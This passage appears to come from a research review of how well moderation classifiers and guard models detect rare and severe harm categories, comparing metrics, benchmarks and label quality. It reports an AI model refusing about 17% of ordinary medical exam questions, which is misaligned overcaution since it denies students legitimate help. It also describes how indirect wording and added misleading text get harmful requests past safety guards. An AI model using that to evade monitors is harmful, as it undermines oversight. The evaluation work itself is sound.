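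AUPRC falls with prevalence, but OpenAI and many others still use it for rare categories. The argument for using it is that AUROC can make a classifier look more useful than it is. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) compares two sets of 20 items, one with ten positives and the other with five. A classifier with a recall of 60% and a false positive rate of 40% is 60% accurate on both sets, but its precision, the share of its flags that are correct, falls from 60% on the first to 33% on the second. AUROC does not reflect this drop because it is calculated from recall and the false positive rate, which are the same for both sets.

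Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, accept the same arithmetic but draw the opposite conclusion. They simulated three classifiers of different quality on 10,000 items, of which 50%, 10% or 1% were positive, and repeated this 1,000 times. Each classifier's typical AUROC stayed the same whatever the share of positives, while its AUPRC changed drastically. At one threshold, the same classifier had a precision of 87% when 10% of the items were positive and 39% when 1% were. In their view, AUROC measures the classifier itself, while AUPRC also depends on the dataset used to test it.

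Saito and Rehmsmeier have a point, however, that two classifiers can have the same AUROC even though one is much better among the highest-scoring items. AUROC covers every possible threshold, including ones that flag a fifth of all harmless messages, which no moderation team could use. Richardson and colleagues suggest measuring only the part of the curve with a false positive rate below 10%, and this measure still does not vary with prevalence. For threatening hate in the earlier example, the limit would have to be hundreds of times lower, because the useful thresholds have false positive rates of around 0.015%.

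*A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows exactly how the two metrics differ. Both can be calculated from the false positive rates obtained by setting the threshold at each harmful item's score. AUROC is 1 minus the average of those rates. AUPRC first divides each rate by the share of all items that score above the threshold, then multiplies the average by the share of harmless items and subtracts the result from 1. The division gives more weight to high thresholds, where the classifier flags few items. If a harmless item scores just above a harmful one, swapping the two raises AUROC by the same amount wherever they are in the ranking, but it raises AUPRC more if they are near the top.

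McDermott and colleagues conclude that imbalance is no reason to prefer AUPRC. They recommend AUROC when misses are a serious problem, as in cancer screening, and AUPRC when false alarms are a serious problem and fairness between groups is not a concern. They searched over 1.5 million papers and found 424 claiming that AUPRC is better for imbalanced data, 167 of them without a citation.

They also found that choosing models by AUPRC can harm groups in which positives are rarer. In a simulation where positives made up 5% of one group and 1% of another, improvements chosen by AUPRC mostly benefited the 5% group. Under one procedure, the AUROC for the 1% group fell. In content moderation, the groups could be two languages, with threats more common in one. The effect was mild on real data, and the results were mixed where the groups had similar prevalence.

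McDermott and colleagues' advice on weighing errors fits severe harms only in part. Missing a threat is serious, which favours AUROC, but they assume that anyone who worries about misses will choose a low threshold. A service with few reviewers can't do that, because it can review only the items near the top of the ranking, where AUPRC puts most of its weight.

AUROC is the better of the two scores for testing whether classifiers recognise rare harms worse, because a difference in prevalence cannot by itself cause a difference in AUROC. But it is a poor guide to whether a classifier is ready to use. In the earlier example, more than 98% of the classifier's flags for threatening hate are wrong, even though its AUROC is about 0.995.

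### Restating precision at a common prevalence

Another way to compare categories fairly is to calculate the precision each would have if all were equally common. Recall and the false positive rate at a given threshold do not depend on prevalence, so anyone who has both can use the formula to calculate precision at any prevalence.

The ranking of two categories by precision can reverse when their prevalence is made equal. Suppose a classifier has a recall of 80% on both insults and threats. Its precision is 80% on insults, which make up 30% of the test set, and 60% on threats, which make up 5%. These figures imply false positive rates of about 8.6% for insults and 2.8% for threats. If each category made up 1% of messages, precision would be about 9% for insults and 22% for threats. The classifier is better at separating threats from other messages, although its precision on them was lower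 in the test set.

AUPRC can't be converted this way. Richardson and colleagues tried subtracting the prevalence from it, dividing it by the prevalence, and rescaling it so that a random classifier scored 0 and a perfect one scored 1. All three results still varied with prevalence, because the size of prevalence's effect depends on the shape of each classifier's curve. OpenAI's document gives only AUPRCs, so readers would need the recall and false positive rate for each category at a few thresholds to convert its scores.

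The method also assumes that the harmless messages stay similar. A classifier would probably have a higher false positive rate for violence on a forum for crime writers than on one for gardeners, because the crime writers' forum has many more harmless descriptions of murder. The same problem affects comparisons between a narrow category and its parent. When OpenAI tests for threatening hate, hateful messages without a threat count as negatives, and they are harder to tell apart from threatening hate than ordinary messages are. These harder negatives can lower AUROC as well as AUPRC, and adjusting for prevalence does not remove their effect.

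In the full-data test by Juuti and colleagues, BERT had 54% precision and 54% recall on threats in the Jigsaw comments. That works out at about 97 false alarms among 63,767 other comments, a false positive rate of 0.15%. If threats were as common as toxic comments are in the training set, at 9.6%, the same classifier with the same threshold would have a precision of about 97%, and its recall would still be 54%. Low prevalence therefore accounts for nearly all of BERT's low precision, but the 46% of threats it missed need another explanation, such as a threshold that is too high for a rare class or threats that BERT could not recognise.

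## The explanation from content that is hard to recognise

BERT may have missed some of the Jigsaw threats because they did not look like threats. On this view, classifiers miss some severe categories because the harmful items look much like harmless ones, or because people disagree about which items are harmful. If so, adding training examples and lowering thresholds would improve detection only up to a point.

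### Threats without threatening words

"I'm going to kill you" is easy to flag, but less explicit threats are harder to recognise. "It would be a shame if something happened to your daughter" is polite and contains no violent word. "If you testify, you'll regret it" depends on a condition, and whether "See you at the school gate on Monday" is a threat depends on who sends it.

People struggle with such messages too. For *Cross-Platform Violence Detection on Social Media*, Chen, Beland and colleagues (2025) collected 30,000 posts from Reddit, the right-wing network Parler and a forum for "incels", men who see themselves as shut out of relationships. Three coders practised together until they agreed on how to read the instructions, then labelled every post for violent threats. Their agreement was only 0.48 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect. A majority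 called 243 posts violent, and the coders disagreed about 676. They split over implied threats, hypothetical ones ("If X happens, then people should Y"), jokes, and how likely a threat was to cause harm.

These figures imply that all three coders saw a threat in only about 200 posts, while only one of the three saw a threat in about 630 others. A classifier that flagged only those 200 posts would have a recall of 82% if a majority vote defines a threat, but 23% if a single vote is enough.

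Chen and colleagues also trained a simple classifier based on which words a post contains, regardless of their order. It often missed euphemisms, coded language, historical references such as mentions of guillotines, and threats inside longer, otherwise peaceful posts. A modern language model should do better on some of these, but in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) found that guard models flag blunt requests far more often than indirect ones with the same intent.

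A graver category isn't always harder to agree on, though. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), annotators sorted tweets into hateful, offensive and neutral with an average kappa of 0.50. When they separated violent hate from non-violent hate, the average was 0.67, ranging from 0.45 to 0.79 between languages. The two averages use slightly different versions of kappa, so the comparison is rough.

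### Intent spread over several messages or images

A user might ask a chatbot what time most office workers get home, then how to calm a strange dog, then how to open a window from outside. Each question is harmless alone, but together they could suggest a planned burglary. A classifier that scores one message at a time cannot detect that pattern. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) acknowledges this weakness in its own biosecurity classifier, BioSafe-Guard.

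*Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) therefore labels whole conversations, with separate labels for intent and content. A user who asks for a defamatory message about a coworker shows an intent to harass even if the chatbot refuses. A user who asks for a summary of a forum thread shows no such intent, even if the summary repeats abuse from it.

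*Safe Alone, Unsafe Together* (2026) tests a similar problem with images that are harmful only as a set. OpenAI's moderation service, which received each set joined into a single image, caught 16% of the harmful sets, and Llama Guard 4 caught 6%. Claude Opus 4.6, a general-purpose model, caught 94%, but it also flagged about a third of the harmless sets. The dedicated classifiers therefore missed content that a machine could recognise. The paper's own model did better on violence than on sexual content and gore, which the paper attributes mainly to how explicit the evidence was.

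### Questions that a student might ask

A pharmacology student and a poisoner could use exactly the same words to ask how a toxin stops nerve cells from firing. A classifier given only the question cannot tell these "dual-use" cases apart, so it will block both or neither, depending on its threshold.

BioSafe-Guard produced both false alarms and misses. The three false alarms were for proteins with medical or research uses but suspicious origins, including a tick saliva protein that researchers study for preventing blood clots. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* attributes the misses to the same ambiguity.

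False alarms can block many harmless questions. For *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) gave the model 1,273 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. It refused 222 (17.4%), while GPT-5 and two earlier Claude models refused at most 0.4%. Basic science that students learn before they see patients made up 92% of the refused questions but only 45% of the answered ones. On other tests in the study, most refusals contained no text. A separate classifier blocking the model could explain this, but Okonkwo and colleagues did not establish the cause. If a classifier was responsible, Anthropic could block fewer student questions by raising the classifier's threshold, but this would also let through more of the dangerous questions.

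### The comparison of 14 guard models

The benchmark by Harsh and colleagues seems to offer strong numerical support for this explanation. It combines 67,521 web text samples from RealToxicityPrompts, 11,553 human-labelled prompts from BeaverTails, and 257 prompts from two smaller sets of harmful requests. The table lists the eight categories in order of average recall.

| Category | Samples | Share of benchmark | Mean recall of 14 models | Recall of best model | Missed by Llama Guard |
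| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Suicide and self-harm | 173 | 0.2% | 78% | 99% | 18.5% |
| Violence | 6,703 | 8.4% | 71% | 99% | 19.3% |
| Hate speech | 13,697 | 17.3% | 62% | 89% | 67.2% |
| Sexual content | 11,084 | 14.0% | 59% | 89% | 70.3% |
| Health misinformation | 591 | 0.7% | 57% | 86% | 42.6% |
| Harassment | 23,345 | 29.4% | 54% | 90% | 81.4% |
| Profanity | 5,600 | 7.1% | 51% | 92% | 87.9% |
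| Threats | 17,187 | 21.7% | 43% | 73% | 79.5% |

Threats were the second most common category and had the lowest recall, while self-harm was the rarest and had the highest. Low prevalence doesn't affect recall, so it can't explain this pattern, but a shortage of threats in the guards' training data still could.

The sample counts are also uncertain. They add up to 78,380, but the benchmark has only 43,393 unsafe samples, so they must include safe samples or count some samples more than once. The number of unsafe threats may be well below 17,187.

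Threats have the lowest average because no model did really well on them. They were the worst category for only four of the 14 models, while profanity was the worst for seven.

Harsh and colleagues report that Llama Guard missed 18.9% of harmful content in explicit categories and 83.0% in implicit ones. They suggest that it matches keywords and doesn't understand meaning. The first figure equals its average miss rate for self-harm and violence, and the second is almost exactly its average for harassment, profanity and threats, so the implicit group appears to include profanity. But profanity is usually explicit, and a system that matched keywords should find it easily.

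A better explanation is the list of harms that Llama Guard follows, which comes from MLCommons, an industry consortium. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues, 2026) gives the list's twelve main hazards, which include neither profanity nor harassment. Llama Guard may let swearing through because its policy allows it. EthicalEye, a small toxicity classifier, had the opposite profile in the benchmark, catching 92% of profanity and 19% of violence. The gap between 18.9% and 83.0% may therefore largely reflect what Meta trained Llama Guard to look for, which makes it weak evidence about implicit harm.

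### How the threats got their labels

The low recall for threats depends on automatic labels. Most of the threats come from RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset that Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) built from 100,000 sentences on web pages linked on Reddit. They cut each sentence in half, called the first half the prompt, and scored both halves with Perspective API, Jigsaw's free toxicity classifier.

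For each of seven attributes, such as threat and profanity, Harsh and colleagues averaged the scores of each sentence's two halves. They labelled the sample unsafe if the highest average was above 0.5. But they tested the guard models only on the first half, the prompt. For example, if Perspective gave the first half of "If he comes back to this house tonight, I'm going to shoot him" a threat score of 0.15 and the second half 0.95 (invented figures), the average would be 0.55. A guard that read "If he comes back to this house tonight" and called it safe would be marked as missing a threat. Gehman and colleagues found that toxicity is "usually confined to one half of the sentence", so this could happen often.

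The threshold of 0.5 is also low. *Stop Asian Hate!* (2021) reports that Perspective recommended 0.7. Harsh and colleagues repeated their analysis with a threshold of 0.7, and recall on RealToxicityPrompts alone can be calculated from their totals. The table compares that recall with recall on BeaverTails for the five best models.

| Guard model | RealToxicityPrompts, threshold 0.5 | RealToxicityPrompts, threshold 0.7 | BeaverTails |
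| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen Guard | 80% | 89% | 95% |
| Nemotron Safety | 73% | 84% | 88% |
| WildGuard | 67% | 77% | 93% |
| MD-Judge | 62% | 73% | 94% |
| Granite Guardian | 62% | 79% | 86% |

The stricter threshold closes between a third and nearly three quarters of the gap between the two sources. Label error explains only part of this reduction, since sentences that score above 0.7 are probably more blatant as well as more reliably labelled. The figures also cover every category in RealToxicityPrompts, not just threats.

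Perspective's scores were unstable. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored the same prompts in February 2023, after Jigsaw had updated the classifier. The number of prompts scored as toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676. The toxicity score for "Arthropods are invertebrate animals that" fell from 0.84 to 0.11. Threat scores changed more than those for any other Perspective attribute.

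Label error could account for roughly 15 points of the shortfall in recall on threats. This estimate assumes that 46% of the threat labels are wrong, the same share by which the number of toxic prompts fell. It also assumes that the guards flag the mislabelled samples as often as they flag samples labelled safe, which is 26% of the time on average, based on their published recall and precision. Their average recall on the real threats would then be about 58%. Threats could still have the lowest recall, because most labels for harassment and profanity come from the same source and recall on those categories would rise too.

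The high recall for self-harm has a different weakness. Every safe sample in the benchmark comes from RealToxicityPrompts, and every self-harm sample comes from BeaverTails, from which Harsh and colleagues kept only unsafe prompts. The benchmark therefore has no matching set of harmless prompts about self-harm, such as a nurse's question about treating an overdose. A guard that flagged every mention of suicide would score 100% on the category, and the benchmark would not show how many harmless questions it blocked.

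Jigsaw is closing Perspective at the end of 2026, after which nobody will be able to check the threat labels by running it again. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports the closure and criticises Jigsaw for defining attributes such as threat in a single sentence and for scoring text without its context. People could still label a few hundred of the benchmark's threats by hand, reading only the half-sentences that the guards saw, and that would give a much better estimate of the error.

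### Categories with unclear borders

Some categories are hard to recognise because nobody has clearly defined what belongs in them. Berlin and Swanda had GPT-5.4 label 392 conversations using six definitions of each category, including those of OpenAI, Meta and MLCommons, and compared the results with each other and with human labels. For non-violent crime, two sets of labels typically differed on 20.9% to 58.7% of conversations. The category can include offences from copyright infringement to making drugs, and a short definition doesn't settle which of these count.

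For hate speech, the disagreement was only 3 to 20 per 1,000. Berlin and Swanda attribute this to the category's tighter definition. But the conversations came from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests that has no hate speech category, so the labellers may have agreed mostly because the conversations contained little hate speech.

Long definitions did not remove the problem for people. Three annotators who had read a detailed document with rulings on borderline cases still disagreed on 301 of every 1,000 conversations when labelling them for non-violent crime. Three language models that read the same document disagreed on 84. The annotators sometimes flagged death threats with no identifiable target, although the rules required them to consider the target. On real ChatGPT conversations, replacing one-paragraph definitions with the long documents cut disagreement between the strongest models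 from as many as 66 per 1,000 to fewer than three, but labels the models agree on can still be wrong.

Cruz Filho and colleagues reached the problem of definitions from another direction. They used distillation, which means training small models to copy a larger model's answers. Llama Guard 3, with 8 billion parameters, labelled about 97,000 prompts in seven categories, and the team trained much smaller models on its labels. They then tested everything on separately labelled prompts. These are the F1 scores on 1,176 prompts from the MLCommons benchmark:

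| Category | Llama Guard 3, 8 billion parameters | Llama Guard 3, 1 billion | Qwen2.5, 500 million | DistilBERT, 66 million | MiniLM, 22 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Physical harm | 0.775 | 0.610 | 0.698 | 0.703 | 0.668 |
| Sexual content | 0.734 | 0.762 | 0.631 | 0.646 | 0.664 |
| Self-harm | 0.684 | 0.616 | 0.542 | 0.671 | 0.663 |
| Hate and defamation | 0.513 | 0.634 | 0.463 | 0.482 | 0.480 |
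| Sensitive information | 0.389 | 0.417 | 0.416 | 0.366 | 0.424 |
| Harmful advice | 0.416 | 0.407 | 0.419 | 0.309 | 0.294 |
| Illicit acts | 0.384 | 0.366 | 0.354 | 0.323 | 0.296 |

Every model was weak on the same three categories, although the largest has more than 350 times as many parameters as the smallest. The three are sensitive information (personal data and company secrets), harmful advice (bad medical, legal or financial guidance) and illicit acts (non-violent crimes such as fraud). Self-harm had the fewest training examples of the seven categories, about 1,300, yet every model scored higher on it than on these three, so a shortage of examples can't be the whole explanation.

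Cruz Filho and colleagues blame the category definitions, and their most detailed argument concerns harmful advice. They reason that if models of very different sizes and designs fail in the same way, the category is a likelier cause than the models. The errors fit this explanation. When models missed harmful advice, they mostly classified it as safe, because advice often looks harmless on its own. Otherwise, they tended to classify it as an illicit act, because they responded to the crime and not to its phrasing as advice. The team had widened the MLCommons category for specialised advice to include other harmful advice. They now recommend undoing this, so that advice on committing a crime would belong to the category for that crime. They also want clearer guidance on distinguishing violent from non-violent crime.

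The agreement between the models is weaker evidence than it seems. The smaller trained models learned from the large Llama Guard's labels, so they would have inherited its blind spots, and the other Llama Guard comes from the same developer. Nobody checked by hand whether the test labels fitted the seven categories. The researchers say they had too little training data for sensitive information.

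The gravest harms also fall outside the three weak categories. Instructions for weapons of mass destruction come under physical harm, and child sexual abuse material comes under sexual content. These are two of the best-detected categories in the table, but neither harm has its own score.

Narrowing the definition, as proposed, might remove the worst confusion but still leave a category that models detect badly, because whether medical or financial advice is harmful often depends on facts about the person who receives it. The MLCommons prompts for harmful advice appear to come only from the original, narrower category, and the best F1 on them was only 0.419. On the full test set, which included the wider kinds of advice, the best F1 was about 0.20.

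## The opposing view, that the gravest categories are detected best

The opposing view is that grave harms are generally easier to recognise than mild ones, so classifiers do best where a miss would be most harmful. For example, a request for help making nerve gas is hard to mistake for anything innocent, whereas a request for help with an essay may or may not be cheating. Several recent tests of guard models support this view, although their definitions of "grave" differ and the most favourable tests used blunt requests.

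### Detection rates across 11 categories

Waibl and colleagues designed their benchmark, BELLS-O, so that every category would count equally. It has 100 harmful prompts in each of 11 categories, plus 300 harmless ones. In most categories, the researchers wrote 30 prompts, took 40 from existing safety datasets and had a language model write the other 30. Two researchers approved every prompt, and the team left out borderline cases. They ran 24 systems on the prompts, most of them five times. To test output moderation, they had an uncensored language model answer the prompts in every category except hate speech, and ran 23 systems on the answers.

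The table shows the average share of harmful items that the systems flagged. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The last column counts "blind spots", cases where a system's detection rate in a category is at least 20 points below its overall rate.

| Category | Requests flagged | Answers flagged | Blind spots |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harm to minors | 90.6% | 92.5% | 0 |
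| CBRN weapons | 90.5% | 93.4% | 0 |
| Physical harm | 90.1% | 95.3% | 0 |
| Illegal activities | 86.9% | 90.8% | 1 |
| Sexual content | 86.5% | 85.6% | 1 |
| Cyberattacks | 85.9% | 89.9% | 1 |
| Self-harm | 77.6% | 86.4% | 3 |
| Privacy | 76.1% | 88.8% | 3 |
| Harmful manipulation | 74.4% | 77.9% | 7 |
| Hate speech | 73.3% | not tested | 2 |
| Integrity and quality | 65.7% | 71.5% | 12 |

Three of the gravest categories have the highest detection rates for both requests and answers. The lowest rate is for integrity and quality, which covers cheating, plagiarism, fake qualifications and spam. Of the 24 systems, 23 flagged a larger share of CBRN requests than of hate speech requests (one by only 0.2 points), so a few unusual systems can't explain this order.

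Microsoft's Azure service had the largest gap, flagging 7% of the requests about cyberattacks but 53% of harmful requests overall. OpenAI's omni-moderation flagged 38% of the manipulation requests and 74% overall. Llama Guard 4 flagged 42% of the hate speech and 70% overall. Each category rate is based on about 100 prompts and could be off by about nine points, so some of the smaller gaps may be noise.

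A system that is weak everywhere has no blind spots under this definition. Google's ShieldGemma flagged only 14% of the requests about harming minors, but this doesn't count as a blind spot because it flagged only 18% of all harmful requests. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b flagged 49% of the requests about harming minors, 13 points below its overall rate.

For ethical reasons, the researchers also wrote none of the prompts about minors by hand and used more machine-written ones instead. Most systems scored slightly higher on machine-written prompts, typically by 2.8 points. Even if every prompt about minors were machine-written, that would add only about two points to the category's score, far less than its 25-point lead over integrity and quality.

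Self-harm fits the opposing view less well. Someone may die if a suicidal message is missed, yet the category ranks seventh of 11 for detection in requests. All three of its blind spots are in general-purpose models. Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged 38% of the self-harm requests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 53% and GPT-5.2 67%. The same models flagged 87% to 95% of the harmful answers about self-harm, so they can recognise the subject.

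The instruction may be part of the reason. Waibl and colleagues asked these models only whether a prompt was "harmful", and a model might reasonably not apply that word to a message from someone in distress. When they gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 longer instructions, its overall accuracy rose by ten points.

A category's rank also depends on which other categories are included. The average for self-harm here is almost the same as the 78% in Harsh and colleagues' comparison of 14 guard models, where self-harm ranked highest of eight categories.

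### Clearer meaning

One proposed reason why the gravest harms would be detected best is that their meaning is clearer. In *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 19 guard models on more than 100,000 examples based on over 150 laws and company policies. They also took harmful examples that the five best guards had all caught, added text meant to mislead the guards, and counted how many then got through.

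In the examples based on the EU's AI Act, guards missed fewer in the categories that the Act bans outright, such as subliminal manipulation, than in less strictly regulated ones, such as bias in insurance. One guard, WildGuard, missed almost none in the banned categories. Kang and colleagues suggest that this is because banned practices have a clearer meaning and because developers train guards less thoroughly against attacks in the other categories, but they did not test either explanation.

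This finding only partly supports the opposing view. It concerns whether guards keep catching what they had already caught, not how much they missed to begin with. "Severe" here also means illegal under one law, rather than capable of killing many people. Manipulation is among the practices the Act bans, but it has one of the lowest detection rates in the table above.

*BingoGuard* provides a comparison within the same topics. Its test set has 988 chatbot answers on 11 topics, which people sorted into four levels of severity. Six existing moderation models had these detection rates:

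| Model | Level 1 (mildest) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 (gravest) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama Guard 2 | 8.5% | 39.7% | 73.4% | 65.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 10.2% | 46.4% | 77.3% | 75.3% |
| MD-Judge | 17.2% | 62.3% | 90.3% | 90.4% |
| WildGuard | 6.5% | 50.0% | 86.0% | 83.4% |
| ShieldGemma | 14.7% | 69.9% | 93.6% | 94.3% |
| GPT-4o | 21.1% | 68.5% | 93.4% | 93.3% |

Detection improves sharply up to level 3, then stops improving. Four of the six models did slightly or clearly worse on level 4 than on level 3. *BingoGuard* suggests that the training data is a cause, since most of WildGuard's examples seem to belong to levels 3 and 4.

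Some of the misses at level 1 may not be mistakes. When the researchers added level 1 answers to their own model's training data, the model did better on their test set but worse on other benchmarks. They think this may be because other developers' policies treat such answers as safe.

The levels also mix severity with explicitness. For invasion of privacy, a level 1 answer discusses the subject, a level 2 answer gives general instructions, and a level 4 answer gives instructions someone could act on immediately. A guard that responded only to explicitness would produce much the same table.

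### Agreement about what is forbidden

If people agree about which items are harmful, developers get more consistent labels to train on. For *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, at least four people rated each of 1,500 AI-made images. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.85 on violence and 0.61 on hate speech. OpenAI's classifier caught 68.6% of the violent images and 4.3% of the hateful ones, and Amazon's Rekognition caught 63.4% and 6.8%.

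ShieldGemma did the reverse, catching 37.2% of the violent images and 56.0% of the hateful ones, although more than three quarters of its alarms for hate were false. Neither ShieldGemma nor OpenAI's classifier has a category for hateful images, which mostly explains OpenAI's low figure.

High agreement among raters also doesn't guarantee high recall. The raters agreed nearly as well on self-harm, with a kappa of 0.80, but OpenAI's classifier missed about six in seven self-harm images. Its AUROC for self-harm was 0.95, so it ranked the images well but its threshold was too high.

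Violence isn't obviously the graver category here, either. Nobody is injured to make an AI-generated picture of an injury, while a hateful picture can encourage attacks on real people. The study shows that classifiers can do far better on one category than another, but it is weak evidence that severity is the reason.

### What developers choose to forbid

Developers may also put more effort into detecting grave harms. A test of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash offers some evidence of this. Google's service blocked about 42 of the 100 requests about harming minors, and Waibl and colleagues counted each block as a detection. Most of the service's blocks in the test were in this category.

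Deciding to forbid something at all is a more basic form of effort. Azure has categories for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, but none for CBRN weapons. It flagged at least 90% of the requests about hate, sexual content and self-harm, but only 51% of those about CBRN weapons. This reverses the usual order, in which CBRN requests are detected better than hate speech. Waibl and colleagues ran Azure only once and treat its scores as indicative, but a gap of at least 39 points is too large to be an accident of one run.

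The same reasoning explains much of omni-moderation's weakness. OpenAI's list has no category for invasions of privacy or for cheating, and the classifier flagged 46% of the requests about privacy and 47% of those about integrity and quality, compared with 95% of those about physical harm. If most developers forbid weapons and child abuse but only some forbid cheating, guards will flag cheating less often on average, even if each one enforces its own rules perfectly.

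Waibl and colleagues gave general-purpose models no list of categories, so the results for those models help separate this effect from the difficulty of the content. GPT-5.2 flagged 95% of the requests about manipulation and 93% of those about privacy, close to its 99% for CBRN weapons. The low averages for manipulation and privacy are therefore probably due in large part to missing rules.

GPT-5.2 still flagged only 82% of the requests about integrity and quality and 64% of the hate speech. The hate speech prompts are mostly statements, such as a claim that people in wheelchairs are faking it, so a model checking for harmful requests may not flag them.

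Kang and colleagues found a similar effect of coverage when they tested four generations of Llama Guard on rules based on Instagram's policies. Between the first generation and the fourth, F1 rose from 0.045 to 0.692 for misinformation and from 0.472 to 0.797 for cybersecurity. Scores for child sexual exploitation improved only modestly or inconsistently. Meta seems to have gained most by extending the guard to harms it had barely covered.

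### Matching known images of child abuse

Services can often detect child abuse images, one of the gravest categories, without a classifier. Many of the abuse images that people share online are copies of images investigators have already seen, and a service can recognise those copies by a digital fingerprint called a perceptual hash.

PhotoDNA, which Microsoft developed in 2009 with the computer scientist Hany Farid, is the best-known system. It converts an image to black and white, resizes it to a standard size, divides it into a grid and records how the brightness changes within each square. This produces a short list of numbers, called a fingerprint, that stays nearly the same if someone resizes or recompresses the image. A service using PhotoDNA then compares the fingerprint with those of images confirmed as abuse by trained staff at organisations such as the US National Center for Missing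 & Exploited Children. If two fingerprints are close enough, the service treats the images as the same.

This method avoids several problems that classifiers have with rare harms. It needs one confirmed copy of an image and no training set. People have already decided that the original is illegal, so the program does not have to classify an ambiguous picture. False matches are also very rare, which matters when almost every image a service checks is harmless.

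Fingerprints find only catalogued images, however. They can't identify a new photograph, a new AI-generated image or a written conversation in which an adult grooms a child, so services still need classifiers for those. A classifier's score for child abuse therefore understates how well a service catches catalogued images, but it may be a fair guide to how well the service catches new material.

### Blunt requests and easy negatives

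The high scores for grave categories come largely from prompts so blunt that no careful person would send them. In one of the CBRN prompts, the user simply asks how to make a deadly biological weapon. Karne tested how much bluntness helps detection, using 647 harmful requests in three versions that stated the same aim more or less directly. Karne set each guard's threshold so that the guard flagged 1% of ordinary chat messages.

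Qwen Guard, which had the highest detection rate on requests in BELLS-O, flagged 99% of the blunt versions and 40% of the indirect ones. Llama Guard 3's rate fell from 94% to 15%. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard had the smallest drop of the four guards, from 76% to 59%.

Another experiment suggests that guards partly mistake bluntness for harm. Karne measured the average difference in Qwen Guard's internal activity between indirect and blunt requests, then added that difference while the guard processed indirect requests that a chatbot had answered. The text stayed the same, but the guard flagged 100% of these requests, up from 26%. Adding a difference calculated only from harmless requests worked nearly as well.

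This weakens the argument from clear meaning, because the clarity of a grave request depends on its wording. Karne found the same pattern within every harm category, including the gravest. The gravest categories might still be detected better than milder ones when all the requests are indirect, but BELLS-O can't show whether they are, because Waibl and colleagues report results for disguised requests by type of disguise and not by harm category.

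The harmless prompts in BELLS-O are easy too. They are everyday requests, and the systems wrongly flagged 1.4% of them on average. As with self-harm in the comparison of 14 guard models, the test can't show how many legitimate questions about a grave subject a guard would block.

The equal samples make the categories easy to compare, but they also remove the effect of prevalence on precision. Although Qwen Guard flagged none of the 300 harmless prompts, its actual false positive rate could still be as high as 1.3%, which would mean 13,000 false alarms per million harmless messages.

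A larger gap concerns uplift, meaning help that makes someone more able to cause harm. For CBRN weapons, the most worrying user may be a trained scientist who needs help with one difficult step and whose question may look like ordinary laboratory work. BELLS-O excludes such borderline requests. Waibl and colleagues also did not check whether the harmful answers were correct, because they lacked the expertise and consider this separate from a guard's task. Some of the CBRN answers could therefore be useless to a weapon maker, but a guard gets the same credit for flagging them as for flagging real help. Dedicated CBRN classifiers address this problem more directly than the general guards in the benchmark.

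### Two levels of hateful content

Some results appear to contradict the opposing view outright. Tan, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *LIONGUARD 2*, describe a classifier that the Singapore government uses. Their list divides hateful content into two levels. The lower one, "discriminatory", covers negative stereotypes and insults aimed at protected groups, and the higher one, "hate speech", covers calls for action or violence against them. They compared several systems on RabakBench, a benchmark of Singaporean text, and most had a much lower F1 on the graver level:

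| System | F1, discriminatory | F1, hate speech |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | 71.2% | 39.1% |
| Google Model Armor | 56.1% | 33.4% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 50.1% | 34.5% |
| OpenAI moderation | 43.0% | 19.6% |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 24.5% | 61.2% |

OpenAI's score falls by more than half, but this doesn't show that its classifier misses more of the graver texts. OpenAI's labels don't match the two levels, so Tan and colleagues counted its general label "hate" as a prediction of both. When the classifier correctly flags a stereotype as hate, that counts as a hit at the lower level and a false alarm at the higher one.

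An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a benchmark has 200 texts that are only discriminatory and 50 that are hate speech, which also counts as discriminatory, as it does on the Singapore list. A classifier with a single "hate" label flags half of each group and nothing else. At the lower level, it catches 125 of 250 texts with no false alarms, so its recall is 50%, its precision 100% and its F1 67%. At the higher level, it catches 25 of 50, so its recall is still 50%, but the other 100 flags now count as false alarms, which lowers its precision to 20% and its F1 to 29%.

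Amazon, Google and Llama Guard 4 also use labels that cover both levels, so the same effect could explain their lower scores. Azure also has a single label for hate, but it scored higher on the more severe level. That could happen if it mostly flags explicit calls for harm and lets stereotypes pass.

The other categories show no consistent pattern. Tan and colleagues also divide sexual content, self-harm and misconduct into two levels. Counting hateful content, they report scores for both levels in 13 combinations of system and category. F1 is lower for the graver level in seven of these and higher in six. For misconduct, all three systems scored on both levels did better on illegal acts than on merely unacceptable ones.

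### When each ordering appears

Guards usually detect the graver category better when a test compares unrelated topics, uses blunt requests and measures recall. This result is also more likely if nearly every developer forbids the graver harm. A company that tested its guard on plain requests for weapons and for plagiarised essays would probably find that it caught a larger share of the weapons requests.

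The graver category usually scores lower when it is a small part of a broader one and the metric depends on precision, as F1 and AUPRC do. The standard example is threatening hate, a subcategory of hate. A grave category can also have lower recall if the developer's list of categories omits it, as Azure's omits CBRN weapons, or if the danger depends on facts missing from the message, such as who is asking.

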